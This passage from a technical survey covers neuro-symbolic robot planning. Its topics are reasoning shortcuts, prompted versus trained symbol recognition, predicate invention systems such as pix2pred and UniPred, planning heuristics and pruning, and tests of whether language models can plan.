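| Add a second task, such as a lamp that needs both switches up | Removes it | Someone has to find a suitable task and collect its answers |
| Make the network redraw the image from its concepts | None | A second network to train |
| Train several networks and compare them | May reveal it, but cannot say which network is right | Several times the computation |

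The second task works because a swapped network would output 0, 0 when both switches are up and predict that the new lamp is off. Redrawing the image fails because the second network can learn to draw "up" as a lowered switch. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports the same failure in an experiment, where the learned concepts were wrong but good enough to reconstruct the input. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which tie each concept to reference examples. This is a lighter form of direct labelling but still depends on having the right examples.

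Engineers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, like the one in exclusive-or. It uses a logic solver to list every alternative assignment of concepts that satisfies the rules, then adds constraints until no alternatives remain. The added constraints must be true, though, and no rule about this corridor lamp can distinguish up from down. Even when engineers can't eliminate every alternative, the search identifies which concepts need labels. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding an effective remedy without substantial labelling is still an open problem.

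### Whether this training is still needed

Vision-language models can already recognise a raised switch fairly well because they were trained on captions and other text that name things directly. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that such foundation models (large models trained on broad data for many uses) remove much of the need to train recognisers from answers. They keep the symbolic program but get its symbols by prompting a foundation model, which they call neuro-symbolic prompting.

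They compared it with two training systems, Scallop and ISED, which, like DeepProbLog, learn from answers alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the better training system and of the best of up to eleven prompted models.

| Task | Trained | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 |
| Value of a handwritten formula | 96.6 | 71.0 |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3 | 50.9 |
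| Questions about CLEVR images | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Family relationships in a text | 40.0 | 79.0 |

Trained systems scored higher in three of the five comparisons, so the case for prompting also rests on other evidence. Stein and colleagues note that larger models generally came closer to the trained systems or overtook them. The gap in recognising individual digits is also smaller than the gap in accuracy on sums. If errors are independent and never cancel out, 86% accuracy on sums of five digits implies about 97% on each digit, compared with 99.5% for the trained network. The best prompted models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open Qwen2.5-VL, all well behind today's models, so the gap has probably shrunk since. However, NS-CL reached about 99% on CLEVR in 2019, which suggests that 75% understates what training can achieve there, although the test set-ups may differ.

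Stein and colleagues also question how the trained systems got better results. They picked out the cases where Scallop was right and prompted Gemini was wrong, and checked whether Scallop had identified the right symbols. It had in 14% of these cases for CLEVR, 16% for leaves and none for family relationships. The leaf program identifies the species from the edge, shape and texture, and Scallop's network often reported an edge that people could not see in the picture. The leaf figure relies on ten people's judgements of 45 questions, and they agreed only weakly, hardly at all on texture. There is no such check for digits or formulas, where the trained systems led by 11 and 26 points.

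For those tasks, the argument is that the trained network memorised quirks of its dataset. For example, Scallop correctly classified a badly written 2 that looks more like a 1, while Gemini did not. Scallop's answer could equally reflect skill, since the writer did mean a 2. The test with noisy images is better evidence. Random noise too faint to make the images hard to read cut accuracy on formulas by 21 points for the trained system and 6 points for the prompted one.

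Stein and colleagues accept that some fields have too little public data for prompting to work, and recommend fine-tuning a foundation model in those cases. They also see a place for small specialised models where computing power is limited. This applies to many robots, which may have to check a fact several times a second. They think the main remaining problem is deciding which symbols and program a task needs, since people wrote all the programs in their tests.

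Vision-Language Programs (VLP), which Wüst, Stammer and colleagues presented in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, take up that problem. The method only partly answers Stein and colleagues. It supplies the program they left to people, but it involves no training and so does not support the case for training. The system receives a few images that fit an unknown rule and a few that do not. A vision-language model lists relevant objects, properties and actions, then uses those words to describe each image. A search then spends up to ten seconds combining the words with "and", "or", "not" and counting, and keeps the program that sorts the examples best. For one set of pictures, the result was "there is a birthday cake and there are candles". Without the search, the same model gave "candles", which also fitted one of the counterexamples.

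Ties are common with so few examples, so the search favours words that are typical of the positive images:

weight = (positive images with the word / all positive images) × (positive images with the word / all images with the word)

If candles appear in all six positive images and two negative ones, their weight is 6/6 × 6/8 = 0.75. A person who appears in three positive images and three negative ones has a weight of 3/6 × 3/6 = 0.25.

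Averaged over five datasets, VLP raised the accuracy of five open models by 5.5 to 13.5 points. The largest gains were on CLEVR-Hans3, where the models scored 46% to 50% on their own, no better than guessing, and 66% to 86% with VLP. But on COCOLogic, a set of logical rules about real photographs, one model's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 70.1% with VLP.

Wüst and colleagues also tested whether a model that reasons at length makes the search unnecessary. These are their results for GPT-5:

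| Set-up | COCOLogic (%) | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, no search | 78.5 | 115,813 | 65.0 | 98,046 |
| No reasoning, with VLP | 81.8 | 17,404 | 68.3 | 8,058 |
| Brief reasoning, with VLP | 84.3 | 183,387 | 70.0 | 84,642 |

The differences of three to six points come from single runs, and CLEVR-Hans3 has only three tasks, so they are weak evidence that VLP is more accurate. It is much clearer that VLP uses fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Without reasoning, it used about a seventh as many on one dataset and a twelfth as many on the other.

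VLP can still learn the wrong rule, but a person can read it. With Qwen3-VL, some of its programs for CLEVR-Hans3 relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to match the examples but had nothing to do with the correct rule. Deleting the two words from its vocabulary improved accuracy by 13.3%. Fixing the swapped light switches is harder, because the program is correct and the mistake is inside the network.

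VLP's most serious weakness for robots is that it does not keep track of individual objects. It can detect a cup and a table in a picture, but it handles spatial relations poorly, and planning requires knowing whether the cup is on the table.

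## Learning the predicates and action rules from experience

An engineer usually chooses the predicates a robot records, such as On(cup, table), and the planner can reason only about the distinctions those predicates express. If the predicates for tidying a table do not include "no toys are left on the table", the planner may wipe first and sweep the toys onto the floor. Adding dozens of extra predicates does not solve the problem, because each one gives the vision system more facts to get wrong. Predicates based on everyday words can also set the wrong threshold. For example, a bin lid raised by 50 degrees is open in ordinary English, but the gripper may need it raised by 60 degrees.

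In PDDL-ART, a VLM writes the predicates instead of an engineer. But a VLM's list can be just as incomplete, so a robot that builds its own vocabulary needs a way to tell which predicates its planner requires.

### Symbols that follow from the skills

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) proved in *From Skills to Symbols* that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs. In their framework, the low-level state of the world is a long list of numbers, such as joint angles and object positions. A symbol names a set of these states and includes a test for whether the robot's current state belongs to the set. For example, "the bin is open" names every state in which the lid is up.

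Each skill o has a starting set I(o), which contains the states where the robot can begin it. If the robot might be anywhere in a set of states Z, then Im(Z, o) is the set of states where it might end up after running o. A plan that runs o₁ and then o₂ is certain to be executable exactly when

Z ⊆ I(o₁) and Im(Z, o₁) ⊆ I(o₂)

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". For example, suppose a state consists of only two numbers, the gripper's position in centimetres and the lid's angle in degrees. The skill Reach can start from any state, brings the gripper to between 48 and 52 cm, and does not move the lid. The skill Grasp works if the gripper is between 45 and 55 cm and the lid is at 60 degrees or more.

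- If the lid starts between 70 and 90 degrees, Reach ends with the gripper at 48 to 52 and the lid still at 70 to 90. Every such state is in Grasp's starting set, so the plan will work.
- If the lid could start anywhere from 50 to 90 degrees, some of the resulting states have the lid too low. The two sets overlap, but the first is not inside the second, so the plan might fail.

Longer plans repeat the same test at every step. Because the test is exact, any correct way of checking plans has to make the same comparisons. Konidaris and colleagues conclude that symbols for where skills start, and a way to compute where they end, are necessary and sufficient for this kind of planning. In the example, the robot needs a symbol for "lid at 60 degrees or more" because Grasp depends on it. A robot with a slimmer gripper would need a different threshold, but neither robot needs a symbol for the lid's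 colour.

Computing where a skill ends can be arbitrarily hard, but it is easy for two common types of skill. Some skills always end in the same small region, wherever they began. Each of these needs just two symbols, one for its start and one for its end, and planning becomes a search through a graph that links each skill to those that can follow it. Other skills, like Reach, set some of the numbers and leave the rest unchanged. These lead to STRIPS-style operators.

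The number of symbols depends on the robot's skills, not on how complicated its body and sensors are. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock, and has skills for approaching each object, picking up the key and using it. Four true-or-false facts are enough: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. The same four facts are enough for a real robot with cameras and for a dot on a small grid.

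Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory on a two-armed mobile robot that had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A switch turned on a light in the cupboard so bright that the robot could not detect anything inside, and the open cupboard door blocked the way to the switch. Nobody wrote these constraints into the skills. The researchers recorded 167 skill executions, chosen by hand to cover the situations evenly, and compressed each state to 30 numbers. From this data the robot learned 12 operators. The operator for driving to the cooler deletes one symbol and adds another. Pictures of the states matching these symbols show the robot at the cupboard and at the cooler, two concepts it learned without being given words for them.

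Real skills sometimes fail, so the researchers also developed a version that replaces sets of states with probability distributions. In a simple video game, an agent learned that one jump reaches a ledge only about half the time. It built 345 such rules, and a standard planner using them took 0.18 seconds to work out how to fetch the treasure and return home, a task that requires at least 42 skill executions. Many of the rules described places the player could never reach, because the learned sets of starting states were too broad where the agent had no data.

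These symbols have no variables. The robot learns something like "the bottle is in the cooler", which does not carry over to a jar, whereas In(x, y) would. *Learning Portable Representations* calls this dependence on the current task a major shortcoming of the framework. Without variables, operators lose much of their appeal for compositional generalisation, and later systems have mostly tried to learn predicates with variables from the start.

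### Operators from before-and-after facts

Once the predicates are fixed, a program can learn operators from demonstrations fairly mechanically. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use a common method that compares the facts before and after each skill. Suppose a person wipes two surfaces:

| | First wipe | Second wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Facts before | Holding(eraser), NothingOn(desk), Dirty(desk), LampOn | Holding(sponge), NothingOn(bench), Dirty(bench) |
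| Facts after | Holding(eraser), NothingOn(desk), Clean(desk), LampOn | Holding(sponge), NothingOn(bench), Clean(bench) |

The program groups executions of the same skill that changed the same kinds of facts, and replaces the particular objects with variables. Both wipes removed Dirty(y) and added Clean(y), so these changes become the effects. The preconditions are the facts that held before every execution in the group, which here are Holding(x), NothingOn(y) and Dirty(y). The program excludes LampOn because it held before only one of the wipes.

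If the lamp had been on both times, LampOn would have become a precondition, and the robot would refuse to wipe in the dark. Successful demonstrations cannot expose such a mistake, because nobody tries the action without the supposed requirement. Errors in the facts also cause trouble. One wrong "false" can remove a real precondition, and one spurious change can create an extra operator. In their simulated tests, Athalye and colleagues therefore kept any precondition that held in at least 80% of a group, and discarded operators that covered less than 5% of a skill's executions. (Researchers at Tufts University have built another robot system that learns its planning rules.)

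### Choosing predicates by planning cost

The quality of the operators depends on the predicates, so the next step is to choose those automatically, which researchers call predicate invention. Tom Silver, Rohan Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, start with a large pool of candidates that a fixed grammar generates from measured features, such as "x's height is below 0.5". ("Bilevel" means that a symbolic planner chooses the steps and a separate procedure fills in details such as the grasp angle.) Their program begins with little more than the predicates that describe the goals and repeatedly adds the most useful candidate:

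ψ* = the candidate ψ that minimises J(Ψ ∪ {ψ})

Here Ψ is the set selected so far and J is an estimate of planning effort. To calculate J, the program learns operators from the enlarged set and runs a planner on the training tasks. J is low if the planner reproduces the demonstrated plans and considers few alternatives (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*). The program stops when no candidate lowers J.

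In the demonstrations for Athalye and colleagues' simulated burger kitchen, the robot picks up a patty, puts it on the grill, cooks it, picks it up again and places it on a bun. Without the predicate Cooked(patty), the facts are the same before and after cooking, so the learned Cook operator has no effect and the planner skips it, moving the raw patty straight to the bun. This set of predicates scores worse because the resulting plan is three steps shorter than the demonstrated one. Adding Cooked gives Cook an effect and the final Place a precondition, and the planner then finds the demonstrated sequence.

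Choosing predicates by planning cost avoids two problems with choosing those whose operators best predict the recorded changes. First, IsTable(x) never changes, so operators can predict it perfectly, but it does not by itself help the planner make a burger. Second, a very large set of predicates can distinguish every recorded moment from every other. The program can then write a separate rule for each moment, which fits the data exactly and applies to nothing new. A predicate that merely adds detail does not lower the planning cost.

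Another limitation is that the score uses only the training tasks, so a predicate that matters only in other situations cannot improve it.

### pix2pred: candidates from a vision-language model

A grammar over positions and sizes cannot easily express "cooked", which depends on how the patty looks. Athalye and colleagues' system, pix2pred, adds candidates from a VLM and then applies much the same selection method. It works in five steps:

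1. **Propose.** The VLM receives the images from before and after each skill in a demonstration, with the names of the skills and objects. It lists facts that might matter, along with synonyms and opposites. For a patty it might suggest "cooked", "grilled", "raw" and "uncooked".
2. **Generalise.** A program removes facts about objects that do not exist, replaces the remaining object names with typed variables and deletes duplicates. Cooked(patty1) becomes Cooked(p), where p is any patty.
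3. **Label.** The VLM judges every candidate in every image as true, false or unknown, and unknown counts as false. After the first image it also receives the previous image, the previous answers and the skill that came between, and has to describe what changed before it answers.
4. **Select.** Hill climbing, the one-at-a-time search described above, picks the predicates that lower planning cost and learns their operators. It stops once the improvement falls below a set threshold.
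5. **Plan.** In a new scene, the VLM judges only the selected predicates, and a classical planner finds a sequence of skills.

The first step deliberately includes synonyms because the VLM may judge "cooked" reliably but "prepared" inconsistently. Inconsistent labels produce bad operators, so selection tends to keep the wording the VLM judges consistently.

For the real-world tests, a person performed the tasks by hand while a camera recorded their point of view. The robot was Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Six demonstrations covered cleaning. In four, the person cleared an object off a table, picked up an eraser and wiped, and in the other two they tipped an object out of a narrow bin and moved it to another bin. Ten more demonstrations covered a juicing machine. Athalye and colleagues compared pix2pred with ViLa, in which a VLM writes the plan directly. They added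 the same demonstrations to ViLa's prompt. Each cell shows how many correct plans the system produced from three starting states.

| Change from training | Cleaning, pix2pred | Cleaning, ViLa | Juicing, pix2pred | Juicing, ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

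In total, pix2pred produced 25 correct plans out of 30 and ViLa produced 16. These totals are more informative than any single comparison because each method had only three attempts at each task. The second new cleaning goal repeats the eraser task with a bin so narrow that the robot should tip it out first. Spot carried out the whole sequence, which no demonstration had contained. But ViLa also planned it correctly all three times, so this task is not evidence that learned predicates were necessary. The clearest difference in cleaning came from the other new goal, wiping the table and then putting both the eraser and an object from the floor in the bin.

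The simulated tests were larger. Pix2pred did best on four of the five sets and about as well as ViLa with demonstrations on the other, a two-step kitchen task. On burger tasks of 15 steps or more, ViLa's success fell sharply. In about half of these tasks, the robot starts with something in its hand, which never happened in training, and ViLa's plans had it pick up another object without putting the first one down. Pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand, and its planner had the robot put the first object down before picking up another.

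Selecting among the candidate predicates was essential. The system failed completely when it kept them all, often more than 100. When the VLM chose the predicates, it picked useful ones such as Cooked and Chopped but also added Raw, Whole and Available, and success was lower.

The selected predicates are not always ones a person would have written. In the simulated kitchen, one predicate is true when a burner's recorded z value is above 1.59, and it becomes true when the robot turns the knob. The planner can use it because it changes at the right moment, but as with the swapped light switches, it would be unwise to reuse it elsewhere without finding out what it measures. The learned rules can also include coincidences from the demonstrations. For example, the rule for putting a cup under the juicer's waste outlet requires the cup to be plastic, probably because all the cups in the relevant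 demonstrations were.

### What pix2pred receives in advance

The robot already has its skills, and people have divided the demonstrations into executions of those skills. The skills' names contain a lot of information. For example, a VLM can guess several effects of WipeAndContinueHoldingEraser from its name, without looking at an image. People also supply the predicates needed to state the goals, such as InsideContainer, and a description that identifies each relevant object. Every object has to be visible at the start.

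The real robot, Spot, needed further help. Its cameras cannot see its gripper, so the researchers supplied the predicates Holding and HandEmpty and excluded any candidate that mentioned the hand. The VLM could not tell whether a cup was under the correct outlet of the juicer, whatever the predicate was called, until the researchers marked and labelled the two areas on the table.

Athalye and colleagues found that every failure in the real-world tests came from the VLM misjudging a fact in the new scene, not from bad operators. The VLM was Gemini 2.0 Flash. A newer one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would probably also improve ViLa, so the current gap between the two methods is unknown. The selection step can also take many seconds to score a single set of predicates, and its results are sensitive to the settings.

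### UniPred: training classifiers on guessed effects

pix2pred never trains its vision model, so it has no way to improve a predicate that the VLM judges badly. Wang and colleagues' system, UniPred, trains a small classifier for each predicate, and nobody has to label any images. A language model guesses which skills make the predicate true and which make it false, and the guess supplies the labels.

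For the predicate "the hand is empty", the correct guess is that Pick makes it false, Place makes it true and wiping does not affect it. In a demonstration that runs Pick, Place, Pick, the predicate must then be true before the first Pick, false after it, true after Place and false at the end. A classifier can learn these labels if something in the images changes in the same pattern. If the language model wrongly guesses that Place has no effect, the predicate must stay false from the first Pick through Place, but must also be true before the second Pick. The image between Place and the second Pick then needs two opposite labels, so the training error stays high, which shows that the guess was wrong.

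For each fact, let p and p′ be the classifier's estimated probabilities that it is true before and after the skill, and let t be the guessed change: 1 if the fact becomes true, −1 if it becomes false and 0 if it stays the same. The loss is

- when t = 0: the difference between p and p′, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are equal
- when t = 1 or −1: the cross-entropy between (p, p′) and the targets ((1 − t)/2, (1 + t)/2)

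When t = 1, the targets are 0 before the skill runs and 1 after, and t = −1 reverses them. UniPred converts the error on held-out data to a score from 0 to 100 and returns it to the language model, which proposes new guesses. A predicate with a low error may still be useless, because a classifier that always gives the same answer can satisfy the guess that no skill ever changes the predicate. UniPred therefore adds a second stage that selects predicates by planning cost.

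An earlier system, IVNTR, uses the same kind of training without a language model and has to search for the effects itself. With three possible effects per skill, ten skills allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for each predicate. On three sets of simulated tasks, UniPred learned three to four times faster:

| Simulated tasks | UniPred, success (%) | IVNTR, success (%) | UniPred, learning time (min) | IVNTR, learning time (min) |
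|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2 | 94.0 | 20 | 85 |
| Blocks | 81.6 | 73.2 | 68 | 216 |
| Tools | 100 | 100 | 196 | 753 |

The language model mainly speeds up learning. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of the skills and known predicates from its prompt, average success on new tasks hardly changed (91.9%, compared with 92.3%), but learning took more than three times as long. Training makes the predicates reliable. When the system used the language model's first attempt at the planning file without further rounds, success on new tasks averaged 25.0%, compared with 94.2% for the full method.

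### Facts about all the objects

Wiping a table without sweeping off the toys requires the predicate "no toy is on the table" to be true. Ordinary operators represent this predicate poorly because no skill changes it consistently. Picking up a toy makes it true only if that was the last toy on the table. A method that assumes each skill has fixed effects will either discard the predicate or learn a wrong rule for it.

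UniPred separates basic predicates, such as OnTable(toy), from derived ones that combine them with "all", "some" or "not". Operators change only the basic predicates, and the planner recalculates the derived ones after each step. With three toys on the table, the planner removes OnTable for one toy at a time, and "no toy is on the table" becomes true after the third. In the simulated version of this task, UniPred solved 93.4% of new problems with derived predicates and none without them. Adding derived predicates to IVNTR raised its success rate from 0% to 91.6%, so the gain does not depend on the language model.

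### Comparing trained and prompted predicates

Wang and colleagues also tested planning from photographs in two real settings, cleaning a table and retrieving objects from clutter. In each setting, UniPred learned from 20 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the robot. The results table gives the percentage of correct plans on new tasks.

| Method | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
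|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| IVNTR with derived predicates | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| pix2pred, given correct predicates and some true facts | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| pix2pred, given correct predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| ViLa with hand-written constraints | 11.3 | 30.0 |
| ViLa with demonstrations | 0.0 | 13.3 |

Without this help, pix2pred did not produce a usable set of operators. It failed to propose HandEmpty and labelled other facts inconsistently in the cluttered scenes. On Spot, by contrast, all 15 of its cleaning plans were correct, but there the researchers had supplied HandEmpty and Holding. The VLM was also different, GPT-4o instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even so, the row with correct predicates shows that judging facts was a serious weakness here, since the choice of predicates could not be at fault in that row.

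UniPred's advantage partly reflects the images each system's perception was trained on. UniPred's classifiers were trained on images from the robot's cameras and became much less reliable with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. Training on artificially altered copies of the demonstrations raised accuracy in such scenes to 97% for InBox and 88% for HandEmpty. At 88% accuracy, HandEmpty would still cause frequent errors, because many skills depend on it. A general VLM has been trained on images of far more rooms, which helps explain how pix2pred could plan in new buildings after a handful of demonstrations. Nobody has tested the two systems with the same VLM and starting predicates under the conditions each was designed for.

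Wang and colleagues scored each trial on the physical robot by giving one point for success on the first attempt, half a point for success on the second and a third of a point for success on the third. UniPred averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval. A person choosing each skill for the same robot averaged 0.87 and 0.95, so imperfect skills and sensing account for part of the shortfall. The researchers attribute most of UniPred's remaining failures to misjudged facts in unfamiliar states.

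### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A robot can easily disprove a false precondition, such as "the cup must be plastic", by trying a glass cup. VisualPredicator, which Yichao Liang, Nishanth Kumar and colleagues presented in 2024, learns from attempts of this kind. Its predicates are short programs that can query a VLM. The robot tries out its skills, and the system revises its predicates and operators by comparing successful and failed attempts. pix2pred learns only from successful demonstrations, but it does not need a robot that can fail safely or someone to reset the scene. Athalye and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and suggest that a robot could start from a model learned from demonstrations and then refine it by acting.

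A robot can also learn symbols without demonstrations or a language model. Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, had a simulated arm carry out 160,000 random pick-and-place actions on blocks. They trained a network to predict how far each block would move, and forced the information through a layer whose units are pushed towards 0 or 1. Training the network to predict well makes these units encode the properties of each block and each pair of blocks that affect the movement. One unit might come to indicate that a block rests on another. The units become the planner's predicates without anyone having to name them.

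As with the wedged eraser, such symbols can be too coarse. The same symbols may describe a block centred on another and one near its edge, so placing a third block on top can have different results. Dogangun and colleagues record how often each outcome occurs. They then create 100 versions of the rules, drawing one outcome at random for each operator in each version, and run a classical planner on all of them. They try the most frequent plans first.

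Before the arm moves, a second network without the forced 0s and 1s predicts where the blocks will end up. Its average error is 2.0 cm, compared with 3.3 cm for the network that supplies the symbols. A plan passes if the predicted result is within 7 cm of the goal, and 94.2% of the plans that passed did succeed. If no plan passes, the system searches directly over predicted block positions. These are the success rates for problems whose goals came from sequences of two or five random actions:

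| Method | Two actions (%) | Five actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, most common outcome only | 45 | 22 |
| Symbols, sampled outcomes | 55 | 29 |
| Symbols, checking and direct search | 82 | 60 |
| The same, replanning after each action | 91 | 72 |

Most of the improvement comes from the direct search, which did about as well on its own as the combined system. The learned symbols make planning faster. On problems that could be solved with the symbols, planning took 0.006 seconds instead of 0.93, but over all problems the combined system was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. The tests used two to four blocks, and the symbols may save more time with more objects if random actions produce enough examples of the rare events that long plans depend on. Dogangun and colleagues identify the reliance on random actions to produce these examples as a limitation.

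### Learning the skills as well

All of these systems start with a fixed set of skills, and each depends on further information:

| System | Learns from | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Konidaris and colleagues' robot | 167 executions of its skills | A memory of areas out of view, and a new vocabulary for each task |
| pix2pred | 3 to 12 demonstrations per set of tasks | Goal predicates, descriptions of all objects, informative skill names |
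| UniPred | 20 demonstrations per real setting | Goal predicates, predicates that never change, skills with fixed effects |
| VisualPredicator | The robot's successes and failures | A setting where the robot can safely fail and start again |
| Dogangun and colleagues' system | 160,000 random actions in simulation | The position and type of every object |

Since the right symbols depend on the skills, a robot that acquires a new skill may need new symbols. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, proposed alternating between acquiring skills and building symbols. In one example, a robot has five skills for moving an apple between two boxes, including one that positions the gripper around the apple and one that closes the gripper. Its first set of symbols must include one for whether the gripper is in position. The robot then detects that closing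 always follows positioning and merges the two into a single "grab" skill, so it no longer needs the symbol for gripper position. After another round, it has one skill for moving the apple to the other box and two symbols for where the apple is.

Other researchers have built parts of this loop. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies Konidaris and colleagues' procedure to skills that an agent discovered for itself. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) instead starts with known predicates and learns skills that bring about particular effects, such as Grasped(robot, stick). *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns both the symbols and the skills from raw demonstrations, using the symbols to divide each task into shorter pieces and training a separate policy for each.

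## Finding a plan with search algorithms or language models

A robot that has a list of facts and a set of operators still has to work out which actions to take and in what order. Classical planners do this by searching. Language models can now do it too for many problems, although prominent planning researchers argued as recently as 2024 that they could not.

### How a planner searches

The standard small example is Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the rules in plain words. The hand can hold one block at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can stack a block only on one that has nothing on top. PickUp lifts a block from the table, PutDown places one on the table, Unstack lifts a block off another block, and Stack places one on another block.

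Suppose block A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is On(B, C). The planner lists the actions whose preconditions hold at the start, which are Unstack(A, B) and PickUp(C). It works out the state that each would lead to, then does the same from those states. Working out what can follow a state is called expanding it. Breadth-first search expands the states nearest the start first, and here it finds the shortest plan:

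Unstack(A, B), PutDown(A), PickUp(B), Stack(B, C)

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied and every goal fact holds at the end. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Breadth-first search is both sound and complete. It only applies actions whose preconditions hold, and a task with a fixed set of objects has a finite number of states, so the search eventually gets to every reachable state. If none of them satisfies the goal, no plan exists. Both guarantees apply to the real task only if its description is correct.

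The trouble is the number of states. Three blocks can stand on the table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million.

### Ignoring deleted facts

A heuristic is a function h(s) that estimates how many actions are needed to reach the goal from state s, so that the planner can expand promising states first. A classic way to get this estimate is to pretend that actions never delete facts. No action can then undo something a later step needs, so the task is much easier to solve.

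In the blocks example, Unstack(A, B) leaves the hand holding A, but the fact HandEmpty stays true as well. The hand can therefore pick up B at once and stack it on C. The simplified plan has three actions instead of four, because it never puts A down. Here is how the estimate helps the planner choose between its two possible first actions:

| First action | Actions left if nothing is deleted | Actions really left |
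|---|---|---|
| Unstack(A, B) | 3 | 3 |
| PickUp(C) | 4 | 5 |

The planner continues from Unstack(A, B) and may never need to look at the other branch.

Even the shortest simplified plan can take a long time to find, so planners often approximate its length. The heuristic h_add gives each fact a cost. Facts that are already true cost 0. For any other fact f,

cost(f) = the minimum, over actions that add f, of 1 + the sum of the costs of the action's preconditions

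and h_add is the sum of the costs of the goal facts. After PickUp(C), it comes to 6, more than the 5 actions really needed. It counts putting C down three times, twice for emptying the hand and once for making C available to stack on.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared several estimates with the length of the shortest plan on three sets of tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.93 for h_add, 0.80 for a simple count of unmet goals, and 0.40 for a neural network they designed for the purpose. All the tasks were small enough for a limited breadth-first search to solve, so the result is weaker evidence about large ones.

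Overestimates matter when the robot needs the shortest plan. A* search expands the state with the lowest total of actions taken so far and estimated actions left. If the heuristic never overestimates, a property called admissibility, A* is guaranteed to return a shortest plan. The exact length of the shortest simplified plan is admissible because any real plan also works when nothing is deleted. The h_add heuristic is not admissible. Planners that accept any valid plan, such as the widely used LAMA, can use heuristics that sometimes overestimate.

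### Planning with more objects

Because the four operators have variables, they work for three hundred blocks as well as for three. Unlike a planner, which isn't trained on examples, a learned policy has to generalise from the numbers of objects in its training data.

A search algorithm can still run out of time, because the number of possible actions grows quickly with the number of objects. Stack(x, y) has 6 versions with three blocks and 9,900 with a hundred, and an operator with three variables can have about a million with a hundred objects. A kitchen contains hundreds of objects, and most are irrelevant to any one request.

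A neural network can help by guessing which objects matter. Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, describe a system called iFlax that gives every object an importance score. The planner, LAMA, starts with only the objects named in the goal and those with high scores. If it proves that this reduced task has no solution, iFlax lowers the threshold and lets in more objects. If the planner runs out of time instead, iFlax tries three remedies in parallel:

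- **Repair:** solve a simplified version of the full task, and add the objects in that solution to the current set
- **Restart:** discard the current set and rebuild it from the goal objects and the objects in the simplified solution
- **Rollback:** return to the previous, smaller set and add objects one at a time

A plan found with some objects left out is still valid in the full task if the operators only require facts to be true, because leaving out objects removes facts without adding any. But it can make planning incomplete, because the reduced task has no plan if iFlax leaves out the one box that has to move.

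Earlier systems, PLOI and Flax, learned their scores from plans for complete tasks. iFlax learns from plans it finds in its own reduced tasks, so its training includes the consequences of its mistakes. Du and colleagues trained iFlax on 200 easy mazes of 8 by 8 squares, in which a robot must move obstacles to reach a goal. These are the results for the hardest 15 by 15 mazes, which contain about 360 objects, including locations. Each planner had 40 seconds, and the average time counts a failure as 40 seconds.

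| Planner | Failures (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA with all objects | 100 | 40.0 |
| PLOI | 52.6 | 24.4 |
| Flax | 39.3 | 23.8 |
| iFlax | 6.8 | 7.8 |

LAMA's 100% failure rate partly reflects the time limit. It solved all the easy mazes of the same size, taking 21 seconds on average, compared with under 4 for iFlax. Pruning also helps less when many objects matter. In a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, iFlax failed 35% of the time. iFlax also needs a person to write the rules for simplifying each kind of task. With four other sets of rules, failures on the hardest mazes rose from 6.8% to between 13% and 17%.

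### The claim that language models cannot plan

A language model can write a plan directly, without a search, but early results were poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34% of them after seeing one example, and it averaged about 12% across several kinds of task.

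*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) also describes a disguised version of the problems with misleading names, in which an action called "Attack" requires the facts "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony". The names make no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved only 4% of the problems.

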